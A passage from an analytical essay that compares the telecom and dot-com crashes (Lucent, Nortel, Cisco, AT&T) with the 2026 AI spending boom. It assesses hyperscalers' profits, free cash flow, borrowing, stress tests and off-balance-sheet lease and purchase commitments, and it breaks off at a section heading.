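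Trouble was visible earlier in Lucent's cash flow. The company made a profit of $4.8 billion in 1999, but its operations used $1.6 billion of cash and it spent $1.4 billion on long-lived assets, so its free cash flow was about −$3 billion. One large reason was a $3.2 billion rise in what customers owed it.

In April 2001 Winstar, a wireless phone company with a $2 billion financing deal from Lucent, filed for bankruptcy. One.Tel, an Australian phone company, followed in May. Lucent set aside $2.2 billion that year for loans and bills it didn't expect to recover, including about $1.3 billion for three customers, two of which were Winstar and One.Tel. It set aside another $1.3 billion in 2002, according to *Exhibit 13* of its next annual report.

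Lenders also get into disputes when they stop lending. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had broken part of their agreement and forced it into bankruptcy. Lucent denied wrongdoing. A supplier in this position can either lend more to a customer that may never repay or refuse and perhaps push the customer into bankruptcy.

Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, had $5.2 billion of similar commitments to lend to customers at the end of 2000. According to Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2001, it had regularly passed such loans on to outside lenders in 1999 and 2000. Those lenders mostly stopped taking them in 2001 because economies were weakening and the credit ratings of both Nortel and its customers had fallen. Some customers went bankrupt. Others ordered less or could no longer meet the conditions for drawing on their loans,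 which let Nortel withdraw or reduce its commitments. The total fell to $2.1 billion by the end of the year.

These loans did less damage than is commonly believed. Nortel lost $24.3 billion on its continuing businesses in 2001, but by the end of the year it had set aside only $887 million against customer loans. A write-down in a single quarter, mainly on companies it had bought at boom prices, accounted for $12.4 billion of the loss. Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts in 2001, compared with $10.2 billion in restructuring and write-down costs.

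The loss of customers' orders hurt both firms most. Lucent Technologies estimated that about 50 large phone and data companies accounted for 70% of all spending on its industry's equipment in 2001, and they were all cutting back at once. Lucent's revenue fell 69% between 1999 and 2002, according to Tunguz, a venture investor, though part of that drop came from businesses it had sold or spun off. Lending to customers had made Lucent's earlier sales look healthier than they were, so it had hired staff and built factories to meet demand that it was partly funding itself.

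Rating agencies cut Lucent's debt to junk, and the company lost access to the market for short-term corporate debt. Its banks held claims on almost all its assets. Lucent stopped paying dividends on its ordinary shares, sold its power-equipment business for about $2.5 billion and its optical-fibre business for $2.3 billion, and raised $1.8 billion from a special class of shares. It also planned to take about 39,000 people off its payroll. Its shares had peaked at $71.25 in March 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and traded for less than a dollar in October 2002.

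Lucent was on the brink of bankruptcy between 2001 and 2003, according to *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010), but it found enough cash to survive because it owned businesses that other companies still wanted to buy. In 1999 it had 153,000 employees and $38.3 billion in revenue. When it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, it had 29,800 employees and $8.8 billion in revenue (Lazonick and March, 2010).

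Nortel also survived the crash, but its debt rose from 6% to 47% of its total capital in a single year as losses reduced shareholders' equity. It went bankrupt in the next recession.

### What separated survivors from failures

Size was a poor guide to which firms survived the crashes. WorldCom, Lucent and Nortel were all many times larger than Amazon. Size did help Lucent in one respect, because it had more assets to sell than a smaller company would have had.

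A company's dependence on other firms' spending explains how far its revenue fell better than it explains whether it failed. Cisco sold equipment to many of the same phone companies as Lucent, and it too had promised loans to customers, about $2.4 billion by Tunguz's figures. But its revenue fell only about 15% in the year after the boom, partly because it also sold office network equipment to ordinary businesses. Ciena, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, had no such sales to fall back on. Its revenue fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, according to Smith, but it had raised well over a billion dollars from investors in early 2001 and survived.

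Debt mattered more, especially debt that fell due soon. Cisco had none and was never in danger. Amazon owed several times its available cash but had years to repay. Lucent relied on short-term loans and bank credit lines with conditions attached, so a bad year let its lenders decide whether it survived.

Income from other businesses protected a company if it was steady and large compared with the company's debts. AOL Time Warner's income from cable subscribers was steady and large enough, but WorldCom's income from long-distance callers wasn't. Having many products helped less. Lucent made switches, wireless systems and optical fibre, but sold most of them to the same phone companies.

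These twelve firms are famous cases, so the pattern could partly reflect how people chose them. *Patents And The Survival Of Internet Related Ipos* (Cockburn and Wagner, 2007) followed a broader set of internet-related companies that had gone public. After controlling for age and finances, it found that firms with more patents were more likely to survive, except where the patents covered business methods. This is some evidence that having their own technology helped firms survive, but we can infer little from it about companies as large as Microsoft.

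### Do we only remember the survivors?

The fair test is to list the largest firms of 2000 and then see what happened to them. Starting with today's largest firms would leave out the ones that failed.

Tully (2024), in *As Apollo's chief economist declares the Nvidia-inflated AI bubble*, does this for the ten most valuable American companies of that year. The three technology firms among them, Microsoft, Cisco and Intel, all survived, which supports premise 5, although three cases are very few. If the list also included slightly smaller technology and telecom firms, it would add Lucent, WorldCom and AOL, and the record would look much worse.

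Only Microsoft was still among the ten most valuable firms in early 2024. Including dividends, Cisco had returned 29% since the end of 2000 and Intel 152%, while the S&P 500 had returned about 500%. Tully's starting date makes the technology firms' returns look better, because Cisco's and Microsoft's shares had already lost more than half their value by then. Microsoft's 29-fold rise is measured from near its lowest price of the crash.

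The list also includes AIG, an insurer, and Citigroup, a bank, which came through the dot-com crash easily but needed government rescues in 2008. Both were huge and had many lines of business. They got into trouble through debts and promises whose risks few outsiders understood, so surviving the dot-com crash did not prove that they could survive the next one.

### Dot-coms or telecoms?

Reassuring comparisons, such as Powell's, tend to be between the AI boom and the dot-coms. Smith suggests that the overbuilding of telecom networks may be more instructive, since the AI boom also depends on builders correctly guessing how much capacity customers will want.

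The dot-com and telecom comparisons fit different AI companies. Independent AI labs resemble the dot-coms in needing investors to keep paying for growth, though they have far more revenue than Pets.com did. Neoclouds look more like Global Crossing, which borrowed to build capacity for customers it hoped to attract. Nvidia, like Cisco and Lucent, sells equipment to the companies building capacity. No company's experience in 2000 shows what would happen if a crash hit all three kinds of company at once.

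The hyperscalers are the hardest to classify. In 2000, Microsoft had a very profitable older business and wasn't building telecom networks, so it could survive losing its investments in other companies. It still has that older business in 2026, but it is also one of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure. Its survival is therefore good evidence that income from outside a boom protects a company, but weaker evidence that it protects one spending on this scale. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Central Bank compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble and warned that technology giants were piling on debt. In the earlier crashes, heavy debt was more typical of telecoms than of dot-coms.

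Some telecom survivors also resemble the hyperscalers. Regional telephone companies such as Verizon invested heavily, but millions of households paid them every month whatever happened to the internet. In 2001 Lucent Technologies judged that large, established phone companies were in the best position to succeed, and many of them did.

AI could be worse than telecoms in one respect. Unused fibre keeps most of its usefulness for decades, so later owners could buy it cheaply and use it when traffic caught up. The chips in an AI campus may last only six years, so if demand arrives five years late, most of the money spent on them will be lost. But the labs are already renting and using a lot of computing power, whereas most of the fibre had never carried any traffic. This demand is less reassuring where the labs pay with investors' money, as many of Lucent's customers did.

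AT&T may be the closest match for a hyperscaler that invests badly. It earned a large income from long-distance calls, and in the late 1990s it spent more than $100 billion on cable companies to offer television, internet access and local calls over their lines. By the end of 2000 it owed more than $60 billion, and its long-distance income was falling. It sold the cable business and split itself up, but kept paying its lenders. In 2005 one of the regional telephone companies it had once owned bought what was left for $16 billion.

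## What the largest firms earn and what they spend on AI

To survive a bad investment as AT&T did, a hyperscaler would need profits from outside AI (premise 1 of the survival argument) and enough cash to pay for what it builds (premise 2). In October 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta published their results for July to September. These results support premise 1 reasonably well. Premise 2 was true a year earlier but no longer holds for three of the four firms.

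### Where the profit comes from

The table splits each company's revenue and operating profit by business. Operating profit is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, before tax, interest, and gains or losses on investments.

| Billions of dollars, July to September 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: shops, advertising and other | 156.0 | 10.3 |
| Amazon: cloud (AWS) | 46.0 | 17.8 |
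| Microsoft: cloud, Office subscriptions, server software | 76.8 | 40.6 |
| Microsoft: Windows, Xbox, search, devices | 15.5 | 5.4 |
| Alphabet: everything except cloud, mostly advertising | 96.9 | 29.5 |
| Alphabet: cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| Meta: Facebook, Instagram and other apps | 64.2 | 17.1 |
| Meta: virtual reality | 0.4 | −4.1 |

Amazon (2026) reports profit by division in its own release, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the profit of Alphabet's cloud business. The Microsoft and Meta figures come from two articles by 杨 on the Chinese site DoNews, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026) and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026).

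Amazon sells as much toothpaste as ever, as Streitfeld says, but makes very little money on it. AWS brought in 23% of Amazon's revenue and 63% of its operating profit. The rest of the company earned $10.3 billion in operating profit, and its sales included $19.6 billion of advertising, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon doesn't publish its advertising profit, but if advertising is about as profitable for Amazon as for Meta's apps, it accounts for about $8 billion of the $10.3 billion.

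Premise 1 therefore depends on how much of AWS's profit comes from AI. AWS was renting out computers long before ChatGPT, and in 2022 it earned about $5.7 billion a quarter. Even if all its profit growth since then came from AI, which is unlikely, AI would account for about $12 billion, or 43%, of Amazon's operating profit, which is still less than half.

Alphabet passes this test more easily. Google's cloud business lost money in 2022, so all of its current profit could be attributed to AI. Even then, AI would account for only 27% of Alphabet's total profit. But that share is rising quickly. Alphabet's operating profit grew by about $9.3 billion in a year, and $7.5 billion of that came from the cloud business.

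Microsoft is the hardest to judge because this quarter it began reporting under new divisions. One of these, Agents and Infra, combines Azure (its cloud platform) with Office subscriptions and server software, and earns 88% of the company's profit. Outsiders can't see how much of that comes from AI. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion. If Azure were as profitable as AWS, it would earn about $13 billion, or 28% of Microsoft's operating profit, and some of that would come from customers that have nothing to do with AI.

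Nearly 98% of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. The company hopes to earn money from its Muse agent through subscriptions and transaction fees, but has not reported separate revenue or profit from it, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta has almost no direct AI income, either to lose in a bust or to offset its spending.

Net profit, the figure in most headlines, is a worse guide to premise 1 because it includes changes in the value of shares that the companies own. In the second quarter Alphabet recorded $98.0 billion in net other income, mostly unrealised gains on shares, according to StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026). That was more than twice its operating profit. In the third quarter it lost $8.7 billion on shares. Amazon (2026) disclosed in April that its first-quarter net profit of $30.3 billion included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its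 stake in Anthropic. A bust would reverse gains like these without taking cash out of either company.

Operating profit is a flawed measure too, because most of the equipment that the firms bought in 2026 has barely begun to depreciate. Alphabet spends 65% on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last about twenty. If all four firms split their spending this way, this year's $730 billion or so will add about $92 billion a year to their costs, roughly a sixth of their current operating profit. That excludes anything they buy in 2027.

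### What is left after the building

The next table shows the companies' approximate cash and debt at the end of 2025 and their plans for 2026. The plans come from Fitzgerald.

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, Q3 2026 | 42.4 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 32.8 | 175.5 |
| Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | 75.9 | 39.4 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 201.6 |
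| Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | −33.5 | 18.6 | −9.1 | −2.1 | −26.1 |
| Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | 220 | 170 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 720–740 |
| Cash and securities, end of 2025 | 123 | 89 | 127 | 82 | 421 |
| Bonds and similar debt, end of 2025 | 68 | 40 | 47 | 59 | 214 |

All four free cash flow figures appear in the Chinese business outlet Yicai's survey of the results, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). The Alphabet and Microsoft figures match those in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) to the nearest million or so. Amazon's quarterly figure is consistent with the $75.9 billion of capital expenditure reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), and adding the two gives the operating cash flow in the table.

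The companies define capital expenditure slightly differently. Meta includes repayments on some leases. Microsoft's $39.4 billion excludes leases, which would bring the total to about $45.2 billion.

Some of the quarter's figures also reflect events that may not recur. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union, without which its free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion. But the EU has imposed several large fines on Google, so an investor might reasonably treat them as an occasional running cost.

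Alphabet also spent cash building an inventory of its own AI chips (TPUs), which it has begun selling to other companies. Alphabet should recover that cash when customers pay. If they cancel, it will be left with chips that lose value every month. Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001 for this reason.

Microsoft's surplus was partly due to some computing capacity from outside suppliers arriving late. The company had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter, including leases. If the capacity had arrived on time, free cash flow could have been up to $5 billion lower. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

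Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health, which cut its operating profit from $22.9 billion to $13.0 billion. The charge affected cash far less because Meta has yet to pay most of the money. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that it will pay the states about $18 billion over ten years. Meta's free cash flow turned negative mainly because capital expenditure rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion in a year.

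Lawsuits could still leave Meta with less cash for data centres. On the day Meta reported its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over an older privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. Its free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was about $11 billion, less than half the penalty.

### Do the giants still pay for AI themselves?

Drawing on Powell's remarks, Roytburg claimed that the largest technology firms pay for AI from their own profits. That was a fair claim in 2025. By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers had $209 billion left after all capital expenditure in the year to September 2025. A year later, that figure had fallen to $62 billion.

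Amazon's free cash flow fell fastest, from $1.2 billion in the twelve months ending in March 2026 to −$42.4 billion in the twelve months ending in September. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 (Kataria, 2026).

Ehsan adds Oracle to the four and finds that their capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded their operating cash flow by $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capital expenditure had never before exceeded cash flow in records going back to 2011. The five had already cut share buybacks, the easiest spending to cut, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion.

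The four hyperscalers still covered 87% of their third-quarter capital expenditure from operating cash flow, which puts them in a stronger position than a neocloud that borrowed most of the price of its chips. They could also have avoided the shortfall, as Webvan could not, because all four would have had plenty of cash left if they had built at their 2024 pace. Premise 2 is therefore false of what they are doing, but it may still be true of what they could do if they had to.

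It will probably become less true over the next year or so. To reach its plan for 2026, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, well above its operating cash flow even without the fine. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will spend a total of about $1 trillion in 2027. At the third quarter's pace, their operating cash flow would be about $700 billion, leaving a gap of $300 billion. If operating cash flow grew by 29%, as Amazon's did over the past year, the gap would shrink to about $95 billion.

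Much of that growth would have to come from AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that "we can fund this plan" and predicted that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He may be right about both, but the predicted growth helps to pay for the plan. A company that can fund its AI spending only if AI income grows as hoped shares a feature with its speculative peers, even if it has a much better fallback.

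According to 王, the rating agency Standard & Poor's also forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for the six companies it counts as hyperscalers, which include Oracle and SpaceX. It expects no recovery until 2029. Microsoft's third-quarter surplus suggests that the forecast fits some of the six better than others.

### How much they are borrowing

At the end of 2025, each of the four held more cash and securities than it owed in bonds, but they have borrowed heavily since. Amazon had $68.0 billion of bonds outstanding, according to the *DEBT* note in its annual accounts. It raised another $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first three months of 2026, according to its quarterly report, Amazon (2026). Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares to cover a third-quarter gap of $9.1 billion. Microsoft had a surplus but still priced $25 billion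 of bonds on 29 October, its first sale in dollars since 2017.

The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance in 2026 at more than $305 billion, which fits this pattern. That is about two fifths of the four companies' planned capital expenditure and far more than their shortfall so far. Firms that borrow before they need to are either preparing for a more expensive 2027 or taking the money while lenders are willing, as Amazon did in February 2000. Morningstar reports that when lending to chip makers and data-centre operators is included, the total exceeds what some large rich countries, including Britain, are borrowing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI's demand for capital may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide.

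The hyperscalers can afford the interest. At 6%, a year's borrowing of $305 billion in bonds would cost about $18 billion a year, less than 4% of the four companies' operating profit, which is running at more than $500 billion a year. Several more years of borrowing at this pace would be uncomfortable in a bust but would not by themselves make the debt unpayable.

The timing of repayments also helps. Another note in Amazon's accounts, *COMMITMENTS AND CONTINGENCIES*, shows that at the end of 2025 the company owed $108.2 billion in principal and interest on its long-term debt. No more than $11.3 billion of this falls due in any year up to 2030, and more than two thirds falls due later. Lucent, which depended on short-term loans and nervous banks, had far less time. These figures cover only recorded debt and exclude leases that haven't begun and other commitments, which are larger.

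### Nvidia and Apple

Premise 1 does not hold for Nvidia, which gets about 93% of its revenue from data centres and has no large business outside AI. If its data-centre customers halved their orders, its revenue would fall by nearly half, whereas Cisco's fell by about 15% in the first year of the telecom bust.

Nvidia could nevertheless survive a severe bust, because it has high margins and few fixed costs. For every $100 of revenue, it has recently spent roughly $25 on making its products and $10 on research and other overheads, which leaves about $65. If data-centre customers bought half as many chips and paid half as much for each, revenue would fall to about $30. Because TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia would order fewer, and its production costs would fall to about $13. With overheads unchanged, it would still earn about $7.

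That calculation leaves out components ordered in advance and money invested in customers, both of which could cause large losses. But in October 2025 Nvidia had only about $8.5 billion of debt, against about $61 billion in cash and securities. Its shareholders would lose heavily in such a bust, though its lenders would probably be repaid. Much the same happened to Cisco's shareholders and lenders after 2000. A firm can survive a bust with income from outside AI, or with low debt and flexible costs.

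Apple would almost certainly survive the bursting of an AI bubble, because it has invested relatively little in AI. In the year to September 2025, its operations brought in about $111 billion in cash, and it spent about $13 billion on long-lived assets, less than Amazon now spends in three weeks. It has relied partly on other companies' AI models, including Google's. If the bubble burst, Apple might sell fewer phones to people who had lost money on shares, but it would have few AI data centres to write down.

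### A stress test for Amazon and Microsoft

One quarter's figures give a rough idea of what would happen to a hyperscaler's cash if its AI income vanished and it stopped expanding. The examples here are Amazon, which has the largest shortfall, and Microsoft, which has a surplus.

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft publishes its AI income in enough detail to subtract it, so the test assumes that AWS and Azure lose half of their revenue. This is a severe assumption because it would take AWS down to $23 billion a quarter, not far above the $20 billion it averaged in 2022, before most businesses had heard of ChatGPT. Azure would be smaller than it was in the year to June 2025. The test also assumes that the companies save nothing on electricity, staff or tax when those customers leave, so each lost dollar of revenue is a lost dollar of cash.

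Capital expenditure then returns to its 2022 level, which was about $58 billion for the year at Amazon and $25 billion at Microsoft.

| Billions of dollars per quarter | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, Q3 2026 | 42.4 | 58.0 |
| Half of AWS or Azure revenue | −23.0 | −16.6 |
| Capital expenditure at the 2022 pace | −14.6 | −6.2 |
| Cash left | 4.8 | 35.2 |

Both companies pass. Microsoft could maintain the $10.2 billion it paid shareholders in the quarter and still save $25 billion. It would still have a small surplus if it lost half of Azure's revenue and kept building at the third quarter's pace. If it lost all of Azure's revenue and returned to its 2022 spending, it would have about $19 billion a quarter left.

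Amazon passes narrowly. It would run short of cash if it lost more than about 60% of AWS's revenue, or if a recession also cut its remaining operating cash flow by about a quarter. But if it saved 30 cents in running costs for every dollar of revenue it lost, its surplus would be nearly $12 billion.

How Amazon would fare depends almost entirely on whether it could cut spending. If it lost half of AWS's revenue and kept building at the third quarter's pace, it would be short by $56.5 billion a quarter. At that rate, savings equal to those it held at the end of 2025 would last little more than six months. Jassy plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, so Amazon would then have to cut more.

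Amazon made a similar but smaller cut after it overbuilt warehouses during the pandemic. Its free cash flow was about −$12 billion in 2022 and, after it slowed its building, about +$37 billion in 2023. It had no trouble paying its lenders in either year. However, the warehouses were for Amazon's own customers, whose shopping had slowed but not halved.

Under the same assumptions, Alphabet would have about $19 billion a quarter left. Meta, which has hardly any AI revenue to lose, would have about $25 billion.

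The test favors the companies because it assumes an immediate return to 2022 spending, as if they could cancel every order and lease. It also assumes the rest of each business is safe, though some of that income may depend on the boom too.

### How far the other profits depend on the boom

Jassy told investors that when customers spend more on AI, they also buy more ordinary storage, computing and networking from AWS. In a bust, AWS would therefore lose ordinary business from companies that closed their AI projects. AI labs and start-ups also pay part of their cloud bills with investors' money.

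Prices could fall as well, since AWS and Azure would have to compete with the owners of half-empty data centres. If AWS lost half its revenue and then had to cut prices by 25%, it would lose another $5.8 billion per quarter. Amazon's $4.8 billion surplus in the stress test would become a shortfall of about $1 billion. Amazon could cover that from savings for many years, but it would no longer fund itself.

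Part of Google's cloud growth looks even less secure. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year, and 王 attributes some of that to sales of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Chip buyers pay once and can then stop buying, so this part of Alphabet's business is more like Nvidia's or Lucent's than like a traditional cloud service, whose customers pay every month. Amazon also plans to start selling its own AI chips for use outside AWS by the end of 2027.

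Advertising depends on the boom in a different way. Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. It credits AI with keeping people on its apps and helping advertisers reach them. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked on 8% more Google ads and that each click cost advertisers 4% more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, says AI is making people search more.

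If these claims are right, AI has raised advertising profits, and a financial bust wouldn't reverse the improvement. Meta would still own the software that chooses which advertisement to show and the chips to run it, and a collapse in OpenAI's funding wouldn't make that software worse. This is one of the better reasons to think premise 1 would still hold in a bust.

Advertising is less safe from a recession. Companies can cut their advertising budgets within weeks, and they tend to when their customers have less money. Meta's revenue fell about 1% in 2022, which was a mild year compared with 2001 or 2009. If a crash in AI shares made American households spend less, Google, Meta and Amazon would all lose advertising revenue while their cloud or AI investments were losing value.

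Some of Google's and Meta's advertisers are AI companies spending investors' money, though neither firm publishes how much advertising these companies buy. In 2000, Yahoo was a profitable internet giant that sold much of its advertising to dot-coms, which were also spending investors' money. When the dot-coms ran out, Yahoo's revenue fell by about 35% in a year, but it had almost no debt and survived.

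## What the largest firms could cut and what they would still owe

The stress test of Amazon and Microsoft assumed that both companies could return to their 2022 spending overnight. Premise 3 of the survival argument depends on the largest firms being able to make a similar cut. If AI disappoints, they have to stop building and absorb the losses on what they already own. They can probably absorb the losses, because writing down a data centre takes no cash. Stopping is harder, because they have signed contracts for chips, power and buildings that they must pay for even if nobody wants the computing.

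### Which spending can stop

The four hyperscalers may spend about $1 trillion in 2027. They have already promised some of that money to suppliers and landlords, while some is still only planned. The table lists this spending from easiest to hardest to stop.

| Type of spending | How soon it could stop | What the company would still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without contracts | At once | Nothing |
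| Buildings under way | Within months | Payment for finished work, plus cancellation fees |
| Chip orders | Depends on the contract | Anything from a small fee to the full price |
| Power contracts | Often only after years | Usually a minimum payment |
| Signed leases | When the term ends | The remaining rent, and sometimes a guarantee |

Many of the chip and power deals are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. A company that orders $10 billion of chips this way and then needs only $4 billion of them still owes $10 billion. The supplier may accept a smaller or later order to keep a good customer, but it is less likely to do so in a bust, when its other customers are asking for the same thing.

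Meta has stopped construction before. In 2022 it wrote off about $1.3 billion of data-centre assets after changing its designs. Its capital expenditure fell by about an eighth, from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. Returning to the 2022 level now would mean cutting this year's planned spending by more than three quarters.

Alphabet may have the least freedom of the four. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reviewed the filings of seven large technology firms and found that Alphabet had $707.0 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, about three and a half times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Some of this is unrelated to AI, such as the programmes that YouTube pays for. But if even half is for chips and power, Alphabet has committed to well over a year of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

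Nvidia has $279 billion of similar commitments to its own suppliers, by Cape Fear's count. If it sold half as many chips, it might not need about $140 billion of what it has agreed to buy, which is more than twice the cash and securities it held in October 2025. Nvidia has earned a great deal since then and might persuade its suppliers to wait. Still, these commitments are a much bigger risk to it than its $8.5 billion of debt.

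### How Meta rents a campus it partly owns

Hyperion is Meta's $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture that holds it, and Meta owns the rest.

Blue Owl's side raised part of its money by selling bonds to PIMCO and other investors. The bonds had an A+ rating and paid 6.58%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. If the whole $27 billion were debt at that rate, the interest would be about $1.8 billion a year. Meta's rent is supposed to cover such costs, but the debt stays out of Meta's accounts because Meta isn't the borrower.

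Meta has leased the entire campus for four years from completion, with options to extend. Bisnow, a property news site, notes that leases on data centres of this size usually run for at least ten years. A landlord whose tenant had committed to only four years would normally struggle to borrow for a building that takes decades to pay off.

Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is worth less than a set amount, Meta must pay the joint venture the difference, up to a cap. For example, if Meta left at the end of the first lease, when the set amount was $20 billion but the campus would sell for only $8 billion, it would owe $12 billion.

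Meta's guarantee on the Louisiana campus makes leaving most expensive in a bust. If AI is thriving, another tenant will want the campus and Meta can probably leave without paying. If AI has collapsed, Meta would want to leave, but the campus would be worth little and the payment would be close to its maximum. Meta has recorded no liability for that guarantee because it considers payment "not probable". Meta's guarantees had a combined cap of $28 billion in mid-2026, according to Cape Fear.

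A bust in 2027 would come about two years before Meta starts paying rent in Louisiana. Meta would still owe four years of rent from 2029, and would then have to renew the lease or become liable under the guarantee. That is a heavy cost for an unwanted building, but Meta would have about six years to prepare for the largest payment.

Meta has since repeated the arrangement in El Paso, Texas, with funds managed by BlackRock. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that the BlackRock side will borrow $12.5 billion, and that Meta's lease again has an initial term of four years and could run to twenty. Meta's guarantee starts at about $13 billion and declines over time.

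BIS researchers call such arrangements "shadow borrowing". For the survival argument, the important difference from a bond is that Meta can limit what it owes by leaving the building, whereas it would owe the full amount of a bond whatever happened there.

Short leases also make the size of these promises hard to measure. American data-centre leases used to last 10 to 15 years, but AI equipment lasts only four to six, so hyperscalers now ask for shorter terms with options to renew, according to Fortune (2026). Accountants count the rent for a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain". If renewal doesn't meet that test, a company that signs for four years at $2 billion a year and intends to stay for twenty reports $8 billion of future rent rather than $40 billion. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) warns about this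 problem.

### More than $4 trillion of promises

In November 2026 the European Central Bank estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of that year. The eight are the four hyperscalers, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that the ECB considers such commitments "debt-like in economic terms".

The Federal Reserve published a similar count the same month and found more than $3 trillion at the same companies, excluding Anthropic, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has promised to buy an enormous amount of computing, but it may not account for the whole difference because the two central banks used different methods.

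Cape Fear rebuilt the Fed's total from the companies' filings and reached $3.18 trillion. Of this, $1.14 trillion was for leases that hadn't begun and $1.93 trillion was for purchase and supply contracts. Only $115 billion, or about 4%, was for guarantees of other companies' obligations. In August, after the date of those filings, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent, which brings guarantees to about 7% of the total.

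These totals include some double counting. Alphabet orders chips from Broadcom, and Broadcom orders the parts from its own suppliers, so one chip can appear in both companies' commitments. Anthropic has promised to rent computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which will use that money to pay for their own commitments. If all the commitments came due, the eight companies together would owe outsiders less than $4 trillion.

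The payments are also spread over a long period. Cape Fear interprets the Fed's figure as a sum of payments due across decades, with no discount for how far off they are. Spread evenly, $4 trillion would cost $800 billion a year over five years but $200 billion a year over twenty. Chip orders tend to fall due within a few years, whereas Nvidia's Ohio guarantee shrinks over 20 years and Meta's rent in El Paso could last as long.

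The commitments are growing quickly. Moody's counted $662 billion of unstarted leases at the four hyperscalers and Oracle for 2025, about 113% of their Moody's-adjusted debt (breakdown in GlobeSt, 2026). 9fin, a news service for debt investors, reports that Microsoft's lease commitments alone rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year. With growth this fast, a reassuring calculation about a company's commitments can be out of date within a year.

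### Could they still pay?

The stress test left out these commitments. *Hidden Debt* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) lists $106 billion of leases that have not yet started and $104 billion of fixed purchase commitments at Amazon, and $110 billion of purchase commitments at Microsoft. To add these companies' commitments to the test, we assume that the unstarted leases last 15 years and the purchase contracts last five, with equal payments throughout.

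| Billions of dollars per quarter | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Cash left in the stress test | 4.8 | 35.2 |
| Rent on unstarted leases | −1.8 | −5.5 |
| Purchase contracts | −5.2 | −5.5 |
| Cash left | −2.2 | 24.2 |

Microsoft still passes easily. Amazon now fails, by less than $9 billion a year. If it had no bonds to repay, it could cover that shortfall for more than a decade from the $123 billion of cash and securities it held at the end of 2025. If all of Amazon's purchase contracts fell due within two years, the shortfall would be about $10 billion a quarter, or $80 billion over the two years, which its cash and securities would also cover, but not comfortably.

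Alphabet is the more worrying case. It had about $19 billion a quarter left in the stress test. If its $707.0 billion of contracts fell due evenly over ten years, payments of $17.7 billion a quarter would use up nearly all of that. If they fell due evenly over five years, it would owe $35.4 billion a quarter, and covering the shortfall would exhaust its end-of-2025 savings in just under two years.

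That result is too pessimistic because the stress test already includes some of the payments. Alphabet's running costs include electricity and programmes bought under existing contracts, and the capital expenditure it kept up at the 2022 pace would include some of its chip orders. But the calculation leaves out Alphabet's leases that have not yet started and $51.4 billion of guarantees and similar backing for other companies. Outsiders would need the dates and cancellation terms of Alphabet's largest contracts to know whether it could cut fast enough.

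Meta had about $25 billion a quarter left. If its $279 billion of leases lasted 15 years, the payments would use less than $5 billion of that each quarter.

Zitron is right that outsiders can't rule out a very large loss from these "time-bombs". But judging by the figures, companies that can still borrow, at least, seem more likely to lose cash slowly than to default suddenly. Investors could speed up the losses. In the ECB's pessimistic case, earnings disappoint while the debt behind the AI buildout gradually moves onto the companies' balance sheets, so their credit ratings fall just as they need to borrow.

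### What a write-down costs

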